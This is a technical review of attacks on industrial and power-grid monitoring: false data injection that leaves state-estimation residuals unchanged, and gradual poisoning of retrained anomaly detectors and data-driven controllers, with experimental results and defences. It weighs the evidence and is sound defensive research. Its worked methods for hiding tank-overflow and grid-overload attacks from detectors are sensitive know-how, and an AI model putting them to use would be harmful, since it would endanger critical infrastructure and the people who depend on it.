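Grid operators already compare measurements with one another, and false data injection is a way to defeat that comparison. A control centre cannot directly measure everything it needs to know about a grid, so it estimates the grid's state from its meter readings. In the usual simplified form, the readings are

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of readings, *x* the unknown state and *e* the small measurement errors. The matrix *H* comes from the layout and electrical properties of the grid, so no model has learned anything from past data. If all meters are equally reliable, the best estimate of the state by least squares is

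*x̂* = (*HᵀH*)⁻¹*Hᵀz*

The control centre then calculates the residual, *r* = *z* − *Hx̂*, which is the difference between the actual readings and those expected from the estimate. If the residual is too large, at least one meter is probably wrong.

Suppose an attacker adds an error *a* = *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any change in the state that the attacker wants the control centre to believe. The new estimate is

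(*HᵀH*)⁻¹*Hᵀ*(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*

and the new residual is

*z* + *Hc* − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂* = *r*

The attack shifts the estimate by exactly *c* but leaves the residual unchanged, so the check cannot detect it, however large *c* is.

In a small example, three power stations are joined in a triangle. The state is two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which measure how far the alternating voltages at stations 1 and 2 are ahead in phase of the voltage at station 3. The power on each line is roughly proportional to the phase difference between its ends. With suitable units, the meters should therefore read *x*₁ on the line from 1 to 3, *x*₂ on the line from 2 to 3, and *x*₁ − *x*₂ on the line from 1 to 2. The rows of *H* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1).

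| | Meter readings | Estimated state | Residual | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.1, 3.0, 1.8 | 5.0, 3.1 | 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.17 |
| One meter changed | 5.1, 4.0, 1.8 | 5.3, 3.8 | −0.23, 0.23, 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Coordinated attack, *c* = (0, 1) | 5.1, 4.0, 0.8 | 5.0, 4.1 | 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.17 |

If the alarm threshold is 0.3, raising only the second reading sets off the alarm. The coordinated attack raises the second reading by 1 and lowers the third by 1, and the residual does not change. The control centre now estimates the power on the line from 1 to 2 as 0.9 instead of 1.9. If that line can safely carry only 1.5, the operators will not know that it is overloaded.

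The attacker has to know *H* and control the right meters, in this case two of the three. The operator can therefore prevent the attack by securing any two of these meters, because only *c* = 0 leaves both secured readings unchanged. Real grids are not exactly linear, so a large attack also requires some knowledge of the grid's current state.

### What remains after the attacker leaves

Replay and false data injection deceive people only while the attacker keeps sending false values. Poisoning works through what a model has already learned, so its effect can continue after the attacker has lost all access. Kirichenko and colleagues consider it the most serious class of attack on machine learning, partly because the flaw remains until someone retrains the model on clean data.

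| | Stuxnet's replay | False data injection | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | During the sabotage | While operators are relying on the estimate | Before training or retraining, perhaps months before any harm |
| Knowledge needed | The PLC's program and signals | The matrix *H* and which meters to change | How the plant collects training data, and often how the model works |
| Stealth | The values are genuine but old | The values agree with one another | The values resemble normal operation or drift |
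| Physical effect | Hides direct damage to machines | Misleads operators into harmful decisions | Causes missed alarms or poor maintenance decisions |
| After false values stop | True readings return | True readings return | The model keeps the flaw |

Like data poisoning, conventional attacks can leave lasting changes, such as rewritten PLC logic, although engineers can find those by comparing the controller's program with an approved copy. An attacker who poisons a detector still needs access a second time to overflow a tank, because the poisoned detector only fails to raise the alarm. A poisoned maintenance forecast can lead to damage without that second access, because a pump will eventually wear out on its own.

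The false readings that hide a conventional attack can also corrupt training data. If the plant's data historian stored Stuxnet's replayed values and an engineer later used them for training, a maintenance model would learn that healthy readings come just before a breakdown. After a conventional attack, operators therefore need to check stored records as well as controllers, even if the attackers had no interest in machine learning.

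### Evidence that attackers poison real models

Security agencies have said that poisoning is already happening, but the published evidence for this is thin. In their guide to AI supply chains, NCSC-NZ and its partners write that joint reporting "confirmed that adversarial actors are already poisoning AI training data". They link to the 2025 guidance by NSA and its partners, which includes the general statement that malicious actors "employ data poisoning to corrupt the learning process", with no victim, date or incident. The guidance takes its figures on expired web addresses and Wikipedia from 2023 research by Carlini and colleagues, which tested whether such attacks were practical.

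"Confirmed" is therefore too strong for the evidence the agencies cite. The two documents are not independent, since NSA and the British and New Zealand cyber security centres signed both. The agencies may know of incidents they cannot publish, and other evidence shows that the general claim is true, because spammers did try to mislead Gmail's filter. But neither document describes a poisoned model in a factory, waterworks or power system.

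Surveys do not supply the missing evidence of poisoning. NCSC-NZ and its partners mention 2025 research in which "several organisations" had been victims of data poisoning, but they do not identify the research, give a number or explain how the victims knew. They also cite a survey in which most organisations had suffered AI-related data leaks, and another in which several reported direct breaches of their AI systems. A leak or breach can help someone prepare a poisoning attack, but is not evidence of one.

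In 2020, Kirichenko and colleagues wrote that there had been almost no widely reported major incidents and that organisations were not very concerned. The lack of concern did not surprise them, because industries tend to invest in a defence only after a serious incident or a convincing demonstration. A less worrying explanation for the small number of known cases is that an intruder who can rewrite a PLC can stop a pump immediately, and so has little reason to spend weeks misleading a detector. Smith and Ingram make the related point that academic attacks often ignore operating conditions and may fail in real use. Poisoning makes most sense for a patient attacker who expects the detector to expose a later attack.

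The access that such an attacker needs is becoming easier to get. Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI warned on 5 December 2026 that attackers had been using AI in campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. The FBI had earlier warned about ARTEX, an automated hacking tool that attackers had used since August against targets including energy and manufacturing companies. US agencies had also warned in August about AI-generated scripts for attacking Siemens PLCs, some disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. Proctor told Greig that the barrier for attackers is now time rather than expertise.

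These warnings concern break-ins, and Skinner's account of the December warning contains nothing about poisoned models. They are good evidence that more attackers can reach PLCs, historians and workstations, but not that those attackers want to alter training data. The FBI's advice to look for suspicious network activity, fix vulnerabilities and prevent unauthorised access would also help protect those systems against poisoning.

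## Poisoning detectors that retrain on live sensor data

If a plant retrains its detector on recent sensor readings, an attacker who controls one sensor can poison the detector without accessing the historian, the detector's files or an engineer's workstation. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), which covers power grids, recommends that detectors prioritize recent data over older assumptions when the two conflict. This also helps an attacker, because the false readings are always among the most recent data.

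Kravchik and colleagues built their 2021 experiments around this weakness. Their attacker takes over a sensor but cannot enter the protected network that links the PLC to the supervisory computers, so the PLC and the detector receive the same false values. Some earlier studies of evasion let the attacker send one set of false values to the PLC and another to the detector. A second sensor measuring the tank's level might not help, because redundant sensors are meant to guard against faults and usually share a location and a supplier.

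### How gradual false readings shift a detector

In the earlier tank example, the false level differed from the detector's prediction by 0.31, and the alarm threshold was 0.2. The attacker cannot send that level yet, because it would set off the alarm and the plant would leave it out of the retraining data. Instead, the attacker sends a level 0.19 below the prediction, which sets off no alarm.

Suppose retraining moves the prediction halfway towards the false readings, a shift of 0.095. The planned false level is then 0.215 from the prediction, which is still too far. After a second round, the difference is 0.12, and the attacker can report a nearly empty tank while it overflows.

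With a threshold of 0.1, the same attack takes five rounds. Each false reading can be only 0.09 from the prediction, so each round shifts the prediction by just 0.045, and the final difference also has to be smaller. A real neural network's predictions don't move a fixed fraction of the way toward each false reading, and a change in one prediction can disturb the others, so the attacker has to calculate which false readings will work.

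### A problem with two levels

Let *T* be the clean training data, *P* the poisoned readings, *A* the planned attack and *V* a set of normal readings kept for checking. *E*(*X*, *w*) is the total squared error when a detector with parameters *w* rebuilds the readings *X*. The alarm score *g*(*X*, *w*) is the smallest error in a recent window, as in the earlier alarm formula. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker has to solve this problem:

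choose *P* to minimise *E*(*A*, *w*ₚ)

where *w*ₚ is the *w* that minimises *E*(*T* ∪ *P*, *w*)

subject to *g*(*P*, *w*ₚ) ≤ τ and *g*(*V*, *w*ₚ) ≤ τ

Minimising *E*(*A*, *w*ₚ) makes the detector reconstruct the planned attack accurately, so that the attack looks normal. The attacker cannot set the parameters *w*ₚ directly, because the plant sets them by training the detector on the clean and poisoned readings together. That training is itself a minimisation, nested inside the attacker's, and the attacker can influence it only through the choice of *P*.

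The condition *g*(*P*, *w*ₚ) ≤ τ means the poisoned readings must not set off the alarm. If they did, the plant would exclude them from retraining and an operator might inspect the sensor. The condition *g*(*V*, *w*ₚ) ≤ τ means the detector must not raise alarms during normal operation, because a burst of false alarms after retraining would draw attention to the new model.

In a plant, false readings also have to get past whichever detector is running when they arrive. Kravchik and colleagues therefore built the poison one sample at a time and retrained the detector after each. Each sample was a sequence of readings covering at least one full cycle of the signal, such as one filling and emptying of a tank. They stopped as soon as the planned attack set off no alarm.

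Researchers tried two ways of finding the poisoned samples. Interpolation moves from normal readings towards the planned attack in the largest steps that set off no alarm. Back-gradient optimisation works backwards through the detector's training to estimate how a small change in a poisoned sample would alter the detector's error on the planned attack, and adjusts the sample accordingly.

### Seven simulated attacks on SWaT

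The detector was a small autoencoder, and the attacker knew its parameters and retraining schedule. Kravchik and colleagues chose seven SWaT attacks that falsify a tank's level reading so that the tank overflows or runs dry. The SWaT recording contains the false levels from these attacks but not the true ones, which the attacker would know. The researchers therefore simulated the attacks by making similar changes to the recording of normal operation.

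Each detector modelled only three or four signals. For the raw-water tank, these were the level, the inflow, the inlet valve and the outlet pump. The attacker could falsify only the level. The table shows how many poisoned samples each attack needed, first with interpolation and then with back-gradient optimisation. A dash means the search failed. The sequence length is the number of time steps the autoencoder reconstructs at once.

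| SWaT attack | False level | Threshold | 2 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Raw-water tank, slowly rising | 0.1 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 4 / 11 | 8 / 9 |
| 7 | Stage 3 tank, too high | 0.2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 9 | 6 / 21 | 15 / 11 |
| 16 | Stage 3 tank, slowly falling | 0.1 | 3 / 1 | – / – | – / – | – / – |
| 31 | Stage 4 tank, too low | 0.1 | 11 / – | 31 / – | 29 / – | 39 / – |
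| 32 | Stage 3 tank, too high | 0.2 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 10 |
| 33 | Raw-water tank, too high | 0.2 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 6 | 11 / 9 | 19 / – |
| 36 | Raw-water tank, far too low | 0.2 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 4 | 35 / 8 | 32 / 9 |

With two-step sequences, interpolation succeeded on all seven attacks and needed between 1 and 11 samples. Longer sequences usually made poisoning harder. Attack 36, which makes the raw-water tank overflow, needed nine samples instead of one when the sequences grew to 30 steps. But longer sequences stopped only attack 16 outright. An attacker who could choose between the two methods would have succeeded with the other six at every length.

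Ten of the eleven failures happened at the tighter threshold of 0.1. Kravchik and colleagues used this threshold for attacks 3 and 16 because these change the level so gradually that one or two samples were enough at 0.2. The rows therefore differ in both attack and threshold, and the table alone does not separate the two effects. In a separate test on attack 7, which isolated the effect of the threshold, lower thresholds required more samples, and the search found no solution below a certain threshold that depended on the sequence length.

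A failure means only that the search found nothing within 300 attempts. In related tests on artificial sine waves, each attempt took 28 to 84 seconds, so a full search took about two to seven hours. Kravchik and colleagues observed that with unlimited time they could make the detector accept any attack on the sine waves except those that required predictions beyond the range of the network's last layer.

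On the sine waves, a large attack could also require more poison than there was clean training data. To hide an attack that shifted the signal by 90% of its normal range, back-gradient optimisation needed 26 poisoned samples with 12-step sequences. The clean training set was the size of ten poisoned samples, so this was a contamination budget of 260%. Kravchik and colleagues see "a certain inherent robustness" in this, because an attacker has to send false readings for so long that ordinary drift may undo their effect or an operator may notice.

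### Why an earlier version found the detector resilient

An earlier version from February 2020, *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It tested ten SWaT attacks on the same kind of detector and reported that the detector resisted poisoning in all ten. Neither later paper cites this result or explains the reversal, so the explanation has to come from comparing the experiments.

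The biggest difference is in the attack data. In 2020 the researchers used the false values from the SWaT recording, many of which lay far outside the range of the training data. In attack 32, for example, the reported level reached 1.81 on a scale where the highest normal level was 1. They could not hide attacks of this size, so they tried smaller versions and hid four of the ten. One of the four needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold of 0.2, and it failed when they lowered the threshold to 0.1. The other three failed when they added two related signals to the detector.

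The 2021 paper kept seven of the ten attacks and dropped three on pressure and flow sensors. In its simulated versions, the false level differed from the true one by no more than the width of the normal range. The true levels were also available, whereas in 2020 Kravchik and Shabtai lacked them and had to work back from the recorded attack to something that set off no alarm. The 2021 paper says that attempts to reconstruct the missing levels were imprecise and would have distorted the experiment.

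In 2020, a detector that modelled the raw-water tank's level, inflow, valve and pump resisted attacks 33 and 36. In 2021, a detector with the same four signals, threshold and two-step sequences accepted both attacks after one or two samples, so the number of signals does not explain the reversal. This weakens the 2020 advice that adding signals makes a detector robust, although neither paper tested poisoning on a detector that used all 51 SWaT signals.

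In the 2020 sine-wave tests, neither method could hide a significant attack that pushed the signal above its normal peak, but in 2021 both could. This is probably partly because the signal's scale changed. The signal ran from −1 to 1 in 2020 and from −0.5 to 0.5 in 2021, while the threshold stayed at 0.2, so the later detector tolerated errors twice as large relative to the signal. This explanation does not apply to the SWaT tests, where the normal data had a width of 1 in both years.

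The two papers are compatible if their claims are read more narrowly than their headlines suggest. It is hard to poison a small autoencoder so that it accepts values far outside its training range, but much easier to make it accept moderately false ones. An attacker who wants to flood the tank can often use moderately false values, because a low but believable level reading is enough to keep the inlet valve open.

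### Other water systems and a simulated chemical plant

Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, extended the experiments to two other water datasets, BATADAL from a simulated distribution network and WADI from a small physical one. In the chosen BATADAL attacks, a false low level makes a tank overflow, and in the WADI attack, a false level increases the dose of chemicals. At least one of the two methods succeeded at every sequence length from 2 to 30. Interpolation generally needed fewer samples, between one and eight when it worked, while back-gradient optimisation needed as many as 135.

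All of these tests used recordings, which cannot react to false readings. In a working plant, the PLC also acts on the poisoned readings, so valves open or close, real levels and flows change, and other sensors record the changes. The 2022 paper therefore also used the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant with 41 measurements and, in this version, 20 controllers.

The attacker controlled one sensor and wanted to shut the plant down after the false readings had stopped, so that the cause would seem to lie elsewhere. In one attack, the sensor reports too much liquid flowing out of the separator vessel. The controller partly closes a valve to compensate, and the real flow falls. When the false readings stop almost three hours later, the controller receives the true, much lower reading and opens the valve. Liquid rushes into the next vessel, the stripper, and overfills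 it, which causes the safety system to shut the plant down.

The feedback made poisoning much harder. Small false changes had little effect because the controllers corrected for them, and large ones shut the plant down at once. The same attack could succeed or fail depending on when it started. The poisoned readings also disturbed the process. In one test they made shutdowns more frequent at every attack size, and a shutdown could end the attack before the detector had learned to accept it.

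To cope with this, Kravchik and colleagues trained two extra models for each attack. The first predicted how the other signals would respond to a false reading, and the second predicted whether the plant would shut down. They typically injected poison only when the predicted chance of a shutdown was below 40%, and launched the attack only when it was above 80%. They used only interpolation because back-gradient optimisation was too unpredictable.

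All four attacks succeeded, with 4 to 11 poisoned samples. Without poisoning, the detector issued 73 to 349 alerts per attack. After poisoning, three attacks caused no alerts, and the fourth caused alerts only shortly before the shutdown, too late for operators to act.

This is the best evidence that the attack can work in a plant that responds, but the attack takes a lot of preparation. The shutdown predictors relied on 518 to 19,537 simulated cases per attack. A real attacker would need a comparable simulation of the target plant or need to experiment on the plant itself, where a mistake could cause an early shutdown and reveal the intrusion.

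No independent study has yet confirmed these results. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, the 2026 comparison of eleven detectors, cites no work on poisoning industrial detectors that retrain on live data other than the 2021 and 2022 Kravchik papers. Its own experiments contaminate stored training data instead. The code for both Kravchik papers is public, so other researchers could repeat the tests.

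*Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (Vakhnovskyi, 2026) describes a poisoning attack on a commercial greenhouse platform but does not test it. The platform runs at more than 30 sites, and its anomaly detector is an autoencoder that retrains on recent data to follow plant growth and the seasons. An attacker could spend weeks training it to accept abnormal humidity. Vakhnovskyi works for the company behind the platform, so the paper is good evidence that commercial systems retrain in this way, but not that anyone has poisoned one.

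*Learn to Adapt* (2022) describes a similar slow attack on a detector that retrains periodically, and states that such attacks have happened. Its example is an intruder who accessed a water plant's control panel and tried to change values to dangerous levels. That was a conventional attack, and nothing in the description suggests that the intruder was trying to retrain a detector.

### What the attacker has to know

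Kravchik and colleagues defend the assumption of full knowledge by pointing out that state-sponsored groups often attack industrial systems. The assumption is reasonable for a first experiment, which has to establish whether the attack is possible. But it fits awkwardly with the rest of their scenario, in which the attacker knows the detector's parameters but cannot enter the part of the network where it normally runs. An insider, a vendor or someone who had stolen the model file could know them, but an intruder who found a sensor or PLC exposed to the internet probably would not.

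The parameters also change at every retraining. An attacker outside the control network can track them only by repeating the plant's training, which requires the readings from every sensor the detector uses. Smith and Ingram argue that an attacker who could read the new parameters from the detector's server might find it easier to change them there than to poison them through a sensor.

In their 2022 paper, Kravchik and colleagues used sine waves to test attacks by someone with incomplete knowledge. In one test, the attacker was wrong about the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters during training. Back-gradient poison designed for one optimiser often worked against a detector trained with another. They report success rates of 40% and 28% for two alternative optimisers, based on 32 successful poisonings in 60 combinations of settings. However, their table lists only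 30 combinations and 16 successes. Their counts of successful transfers, 13 for one optimiser and 9 for the other, match the table, so the correct rates, out of 16, are about 81% and 56%.

An attacker who didn't know the detector's sequence length could also usually succeed by guessing low. With either method, poison designed for shorter sequences worked against detectors that used longer ones in nine out of ten pairings, but poison designed for longer sequences usually failed against detectors that used shorter ones. The tests added all the poisoned samples to the training set at once, without requiring them to get past an alarm first, so success rates would probably be lower at a plant that filters its retraining data.

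The type of network mattered most. When the attacker prepared poison for an autoencoder and the plant used a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in the signals, the attack failed in all 70 combinations of settings. The poison reduced the convolutional network's error by a similar amount, but not enough to prevent the alarm. An attacker with full knowledge is therefore the worst case for the plant, and one who has to guess the type of detector is much less likely to succeed.

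The assumption that the attacker knows the retraining schedule is less demanding. An attacker who doesn't know it can estimate the longest likely interval and space the poisoned samples further apart, though this makes the attack longer. Even with a known schedule, if a plant retrained once a week and each round accepted one sample, attack 31 would take 11 weeks with two-step sequences and 39 weeks with 30-step sequences. The attacker would have to keep control of the sensor throughout, and technicians might recalibrate or replace it during that time.

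### Defences and their costs

Lowering the alarm threshold forces an attacker to use smaller poisoning steps and makes the final attack harder to hide. Kravchik and colleagues found that they could lower the threshold to 0.05 on the SWaT data without causing false alarms. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for an ordinary plant, where a threshold that works one week may cause many false alarms when the water gets colder or a filter clogs.

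A tight threshold can also interfere with retraining. If the plant retrains only on readings that raised no alarm, genuine drift that crosses the threshold never enters the training data. The detector becomes more out of date and produces more alarms. Engineers can prevent this by reviewing the rejected readings by hand, but they then have to decide whether a change came from the plant or from an attacker.

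Giving the detector longer sequences reduces its detection performance only slightly. The average F1 score for detecting all the attacks in SWaT was 0.846 with single time steps and between 0.824 and 0.831 with sequences of 10 to 40 steps. The attacker usually needed more samples to poison a detector that used longer sequences. This mostly delays the attacker, however, since six of the seven SWaT attacks were still possible at 30 steps with at least one of the two poisoning methods.

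A third defence is to run two detectors in parallel, one with short sequences and one with long ones, and to raise an alarm if either detects an anomaly. The attacker then has to poison both at once. Kravchik and colleagues tested this on sine waves, using sequences of 2 and 22 steps.

| Size of attack | Samples needed, 2 steps only | Samples needed, 22 steps only | Samples needed, both detectors |
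|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 5 | 62 |

The gain is large for the bigger attack, but interpolation still succeeded in both cases. The test measured only the number of samples, not the extra false alarms a plant should expect when either detector can raise one. The failed attacks on the convolutional network suggest that two different types of network might work better than two autoencoders, but nobody has shown this against an attacker who knows about both and designs the poison for them.

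The way a plant mixes old and new data also affects how much poison an attacker needs. In the 2020 sine-wave tests, the number of poisoned samples needed grew almost in proportion to the size of the training set. In 2021, drawing a fixed number of samples at random from both the old and the new data again forced the attacker to send more poison, but did not change the overall findings. But old data describe the plant as it used to be, and stored data can carry poison forward. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that when a detector reuses saved examples at every update, one corrupted example affects all later updates.

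These defences all slow the attacker, but none checks how much the detector has changed since the plant last had good reason to trust it. Vakhnovskyi recommends keeping a "golden baseline", a detector trained when the plant first started up and never retrained. Slow poisoning cannot change this baseline, so growing disagreement between it and the current detector is a reason to investigate. Ordinary drift also causes disagreement, so the baseline is a poor alarm on its own. It is also useful only if the plant was free of attackers when engineers trained the baseline.

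Another option is to limit how far any single update can move the model. *ConfGuard* (2026) applies such a limit to predictive maintenance. An attacker could still shift the monitor's reference point, but only at a limited rate, and the accepted readings would show a trend. If the tank's reported level kept moving in one direction relative to the fixed baseline, an engineer would have reason to measure the water by hand before approving the next retraining.

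## Poisoning models through stored plant records

Many detectors learn once, from records that an engineer exports from the historian, instead of retraining on live readings. An attacker who can edit those records does not have to control a sensor for weeks or keep each false value below an alarm threshold. The same damage can happen by accident if nobody marks a fault or an intrusion in the records. *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data*, a comparison of remedies on four public datasets, notes that the "normal" data behind maintenance models often contain an unknown share of abnormal or degraded samples.

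### Eleven detectors trained on contaminated records

In their August 2026 benchmark, *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues measured the effect of such records by training eleven detectors on SWaT records that were labelled normal but had been contaminated in one of three ways.

Random injection adds attack records, drawn at random from the SWaT recording, to the training set as if they were normal. An engineer could do the same accidentally by merging two exports without noticing that one covers an attack. Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the average normal record, which someone looking for outliers would be less likely to remove. Feature noise changes existing normal records by small random amounts, typically 15% of each sensor's standard deviation. For a tank level with a standard deviation of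 100 millimetres, a typical change is about 15 millimetres.

The contamination budgets were 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training set. For each contaminated detector, the researchers used clean, labelled validation data to choose a new alarm threshold, then calculated F1 on clean test data. The table gives averages over three runs, and its last column shows the largest loss across all twelve combinations of method and budget.

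| Detector | How it judges a record | F1, clean training | Attack records missed, clean training | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Rebuilds sequences of 30 records | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Compares how crowded its surroundings are with those of its 20 nearest neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based detector | Compares the angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
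| Autoencoder | Rebuilds single records | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Measures the distance to the fifth-closest training record | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | Draws a smooth boundary around normal records | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis | Measures the departure from the main patterns of joint variation | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Histogram detector | Checks how rare each sensor's value is | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
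| Cluster-based detector | Measures the distance from eight clusters | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | Counts the random splits needed to isolate the record | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | Measures the distance from a centre that ignores extreme records | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

Random injection at a 1% budget was enough to overturn the ranking of the detectors. The F1 score of the LSTM autoencoder, a neural network that reads records in order, fell from 0.881 to about 0.440. The local outlier factor fell from 0.876 to 0.398, nearest neighbours from 0.848 to 0.335 and the angle-based detector from 0.874 to 0.305. The F1 score of principal component analysis never fell by more than 0.045.

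In their worst tests, the three detectors that rely on neighbours scored between 0.20 and 0.22. About 12% of the benchmark's records are attacks, so a detector that flagged every record would score 0.22. Similarity-targeted injection was often milder at small budgets, but it badly damaged these three detectors at 10%. Feature noise made little difference to any detector, which is unsurprising because random errors this small largely cancel out. This result may not hold for an attacker who shifts every reading in the same direction.

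The detectors that resisted contamination missed more attacks when trained on clean data. Principal component analysis missed 31% of attack records, more than twice as many as the local outlier factor. The isolation forest missed 42%, although contamination did not make it worse. A plant that picks one of these robust detectors will miss more attacks if its training data is clean, but will avoid a larger loss of detection if the data is contaminated.

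### Why a few records mislead some detectors

The difference comes largely from how many training records affect the classification of a new one. Suppose the training data contains only the tank's level, with 100,000 normal records between 500 and 800 millimetres and an average of 650. An attacker plans to report 300 millimetres while the tank overflows. The fifth-closest training record is at least 200 millimetres away, so the nearest-neighbour detector raises an alarm. If the attacker first adds five records between 298 and 302 millimetres, that distance drops to at most 2 millimetres, and the detector accepts the false level as normal.

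The same five records lower the average level by less than 0.02 millimetres. Even 1,000 such records, a budget of 1%, lower it by only about 3.5 millimetres. A detector that relies on a broad summary of the data therefore barely changes. Principal component analysis summarises all the records in a few patterns, such as the level rising when more water flows in than out. The histogram detector counts how many records fall into each of ten ranges per sensor. Each tree in the isolation forest uses only 256 records, and at a 1% budget two or three of those would be attack records.

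The autoencoders fall between these extremes. The plain autoencoder declined gradually, to about 0.566 at 10% random injection. The LSTM autoencoder dropped sharply, which is harder to interpret. It reads 30 records in sequence, but the injected records came from scattered moments, so some training sequences contained jumps that no plant would produce. Learning to reconstruct those jumps may have made the network accept almost any input as normal.

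The way the researchers split the records probably made the collapse look worse. They split them at random for every detector except the LSTM autoencoder, so an attack record in the test set could have a near-duplicate, recorded a second earlier, among the injected training records. Those detectors were therefore missing attacks that were labelled as normal in their training data, and their scores are weak evidence of how well they would catch attacks that were not in that data.

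The second feature is a single attack in the SWaT recording that disrupts the filtration stage for 10 hours (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026, *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*). At one record a second, it accounts for about 36,000 of the benchmark's 54,621 attack records. A detector that treated this attack as normal, caught every other attack record and raised no false alarms would still score 0.51. Some of the low scores may therefore result from detectors learning to treat this one attack as normal.

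### How much data a 1% budget is

Ozbek and colleagues trained five of the detectors on 70% of 395,298 normal records, or about 276,700. Poisoning 1% of that training data would take about 2,767 records, or 46 minutes of data at one record a second. That is nearly four times as long as the 12-minute attack on the tank. Poisoning 10% would take about 7.7 hours of data. If a plant trained on a full year of such records, poisoning 1% would take more than three and a half days of data.

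The researchers trained another five detectors, including the three that rely on neighbours, on a random sample of only 50,000 records because these detectors are slow on large datasets. The paper does not specify whether they injected the attack records before or after sampling. If they injected them before, about 495 would have ended up in the sample. If they sampled first and then added 1%, there would have been 500. In either case, roughly eight minutes' worth of records was enough to halve the scores of the neighbour-based detectors. Attack records would have made up a larger share of the sample, about 5%, only if the researchers had added all 2,767 to it.

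Sampling offers some protection against an attacker who adds only a handful of records. If a plant drew 50,000 records from a year of data, it would keep about one in 630, so the attacker would have to insert about 3,150 false records, or 53 minutes of data, for five to end up in the sample on average.

Some of the benchmark's records labeled normal may also not show normal operation. Ozbek and colleagues say their pool of 449,919 records combines SWaT's normal and attack recordings. However, MathWorks' example *water treatment anomaly detection* lists about 449,919 records for the attack days alone and about 495,000 for normal operation. The pool therefore probably contains only the attack days, and its normal records come from the intervals between attacks. The plant took nearly two hours to settle after the overflow attack, so some of these records may show it recovering. The LSTM autoencoder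 was instead trained on 70% of the normal-operation file. If that file has 495,000 records, the autoencoder's 1% budget would be about 3,465 records, or 58 minutes.

### What the benchmark leaves open

All the results come from one testbed, and the clean validation data give the defender an advantage that few plants have. An engineer with labelled attack data would see F1 fall from 0.88 to 0.44 and not install the detector, but Nijsse and colleagues point out that a single plant has almost no such data. If the contamination also reaches the validation records, the engineer may choose a threshold that suits the corrupted model and see nothing wrong.

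The benchmark did not include attacks optimised against a particular detector, so the good result for principal component analysis does not prove that it is safe. Ozbek and colleagues cite older work outside industrial control in which Rubinstein and colleagues distorted detectors of this type. In *Demonstrating Data Poisoning Attacks on ML Models with Multi-Sensor Inputs* (2024), Maisuria, Ohsita and Murata worked with SWaT and trained a second model to generate false values for some of the sensors in one treatment stage. The poisoned data lowered the target model's anomaly scores, and larger amounts lowered them further. But the versions that affected the model most also set off its alarm.

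### Controllers computed from recorded experiments

A corrupted detector fails to warn people, but it does not operate the equipment. Engineers can also use recorded data to compute a controller, and errors in the data then affect the equipment directly. *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) examines virtual reference feedback tuning, a technique for producing a controller without a mathematical model of the plant.

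The engineer moves the tank's inlet valve in a planned pattern and records each command *u*(*t*) and the resulting level *y*(*t*). The engineer then decides how the finished system should behave, for instance that the level should reach a new target within ten minutes without overshooting. Software then calculates the targets *r*(*t*) that would have produced the recorded levels if the tank had already behaved that way. These targets are called virtual because nobody entered them.

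The difference *e*(*t*) = *r*(*t*) − *y*(*t*) is the error that the controller would have received at each moment. A good controller would have answered it with the command in the record. The software therefore looks for the controller settings *θ* that minimise

(1/*N*) Σ [*u*(*t*) − *K*_θ *e*(*t*)]²

where *N* is the number of records and *K*_θ *e*(*t*) is the controller's response to the errors. If the controller is a weighted sum of simple building blocks, the solution is

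*θ̂* = (*ΦᵀΦ*)⁻¹*Φᵀu*

where each column of *Φ* holds one block's response to the errors. This is the same least-squares formula that control centres use to estimate the state of a power grid. The commands *u* enter it directly, and the levels *y* determine *Φ*, so a change to either record changes the controller. Russo and Proutiere prove that, in ordinary conditions, an attacker who can alter the commands by a large enough amount can obtain any settings at all.

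The pattern of the changes matters as much as their size. The simplest controller multiplies the error by a single setting, the gain, to get the command. With errors of 1, 2 and 1 and recorded commands of 2, 4 and 2, the best gain is 2. Changing the commands by +0.4, −0.4 and +0.4 leaves the best gain at 2, because the changes cancel out in the formula for the gain. Changes of +0.28, +0.57 and +0.28 have the same overall size but raise it to 2.28.

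To find harmful changes, the attacker has to solve a two-level problem like the one for live retraining, in which the inner level computes the controller. Russo and Proutiere assumed that the attacker knew the method and could read and alter the entire dataset, but did not know how the plant worked. They simulated a flexible transmission, a standard test problem in control engineering, and computed a controller with six settings from 512 samples, or about 26 seconds of data. The table shows how often the poisoned controller made the system unstable, meaning that its corrections amplified the errors. These figures are for experiments that drove the system with a random input signal.

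| Largest change to recorded commands | Outputs changed by up to 1% | 3.7% | 5% | 5.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 34.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 0% | 54.7% | 84.2% | 88.9% |

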